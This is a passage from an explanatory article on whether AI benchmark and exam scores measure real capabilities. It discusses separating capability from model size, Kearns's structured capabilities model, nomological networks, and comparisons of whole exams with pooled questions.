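The experiment has limits. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real chest pain might give more details or ask more questions. All three models are also old, and a current model may be better at asking for missing information, though a higher exam score alone would not show that. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, the senior author, compared the testing that AI systems need to clinical trials for new medicines and called for tests with diverse, real users.

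### Separating capability from model size

Even a strong correlation between exam scores and useful work would not show that the exam measures a relevant skill, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. If exam scores and work each correlated at 0.7 with model size, they would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other even if nothing else connected them. Law scores might then predict success in chemistry work almost as well as chemistry scores do.

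Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate model size from capability using public leaderboard scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning and language puzzles. The tasks include working out dates, following objects as people swap them, and recommending films. The average rank correlation between two tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that model size could explain.

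Kearns began with two existing methods that leave something out. Factor analysis explains the scores by a few hidden capabilities plus measurement error, but ignores size. Scaling laws predict scores from size, but ignore measurement error. The new method, which Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, joins them. In simplified form,

capability = *w* × log(*n*) + other differences between models,

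transformed score = *L* × capability + error,

where *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is how strongly a capability depends on size, and *L* is how strongly a task depends on a capability. The transformation allows for an S-shaped relation between capability and score, since scores have to level off as they approach 0% or 100%.

In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was partly a stand-in for size. In Kearns's model, the two largest factors explained 41% and 36%. Kearns presents the lack of a dominant factor as a benefit of the new model. But a version with the S-shaped relation and without size gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the dominant factor probably disappeared because of the S-shaped relation.

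Kearns also tested how well the methods predict scores on a task they have not used. The method learned capabilities from 18 tasks, used the lower 80% of scores on the remaining task to see how that task related to them, and then predicted the top 20%. This resembles the practical problem of predicting what a stronger model will do. The table shows the average squared error, where lower is better:

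| Basis for the prediction | Error |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Existing scaling-law method that uses other benchmark scores | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The difference between the first two is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task, in which the model reads a description of a person's day and works out when they could have been free to do something else. Both did far better than model size alone, so scores on some tasks seem to provide information about other tasks that model size does not. However, all 19 tasks are short puzzles, and the study did not include an exam or professional work.

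Freiesleben argues that researchers need a theory of what they are measuring before they turn to statistics. He recommends a nomological network, an idea proposed by psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955, which maps how a trait should relate to other traits and to things researchers can observe. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. Researchers would draw the map first, then build and check tests of simple tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and combine them into a reasoning score. They would then check whether the correlations across many models match the map.

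Freiesleben prefers this to two alternatives. The psychologist Denny Borsboom requires that a trait exist and cause the scores, which is very hard to show for a language model. Kane's approach avoids that problem, but Freiesleben thinks it gives too little help in deciding what a word like "reasoning" means.

A network for a bar exam might predict that models' scores correlate with their results on an independently written law test and with the quality of their legal drafting. The scores should correlate less with chemistry scores, at least after controlling for model size. If all the correlations were equally high, the exam would probably be measuring general ability rather than legal skill.

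A mismatch wouldn't show whether the exam or the map was flawed. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, but his starting map comes from research on people, and he accepts that reasoning may relate to other capabilities differently in models. He also points out that researchers can easily give the same model many more tests, which is difficult with human volunteers. That advantage is smaller for tests of professional work, because experts often have to grade the answers by hand.

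Someone with a narrow task in mind doesn't need most of this theory. A hospital that wants summaries of laboratory reports can test models on a sample of its own reports without having to decide whether the models are capable of medical reasoning.

### Whole exams or pooled questions?

Whole exams might predict work outside the exam better than pools of isolated questions do, because they can include long written tasks and weight topics the way a profession does. In the Polish legal exam, testing only on the multiple-choice questions would not have revealed the failed drafts. Nobody seems to have tested across many models whether whole exams are better predictors.

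The closest available study, *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), compares question pools with each other. It checked whether machine-translated MMLU questions could stand in for tests written in Nordic and Baltic languages. One of these tests, Skolprov, has 545 multiple-choice questions from Sweden's university entrance exam and its licensing exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and audiologists. Another, SwedishFacts, has open questions about Swedish people and events.

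The researchers ranked 29 models on MMLU and on other tests, then measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's *τ*. Agreement with MMLU reached 0.89 for tests that overlapped with its curriculum but was 0.51 for SwedishFacts. If there are no ties, this means the two tests put about 95% and 76% of model pairs in the same order, respectively. MMLU also explained an extra 12.8% of the variation in Skolprov scores after the researchers controlled for model size and Swedish reading ability. They found no significant extra contribution for SwedishFacts, possibly in part because of its open format.

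A general pool can therefore predict results on questions from real entrance and licensing exams fairly well. A whole exam made up of similar multiple-choice questions has less room to improve on the pool. Any large gain would probably have to come from essays, practical tasks or marking the test-taker's working. But Thellmann and colleagues scored Skolprov as a pool too, and did not compare either test with work outside exams.

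A whole exam also has a handicap as a predictor, because its short length makes the score less precise. Random error weakens a correlation according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability,

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a 46-question paper adds a standard error of 4.4 points. The reliability is 5²/(5² + 4.4²), or 0.56. An exam with a true correlation of 0.80 with outside work would then show a correlation of about 0.60. A pool of 14,000 questions has almost no random error, so it would predict just as well with a true correlation of only 0.60. Averaging several whole papers would reduce the handicap.

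A fair comparison would give the same models a whole exam and a pool of questions in the same subject, and then have experts judge their work on real tasks without knowing which model had done it. It would need many models, because even with 29, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.30 to 0.79. Adding the six best models from the November 2026 Korean exam would not help much, because their totals on that exam are almost identical and so can't predict which does better work.
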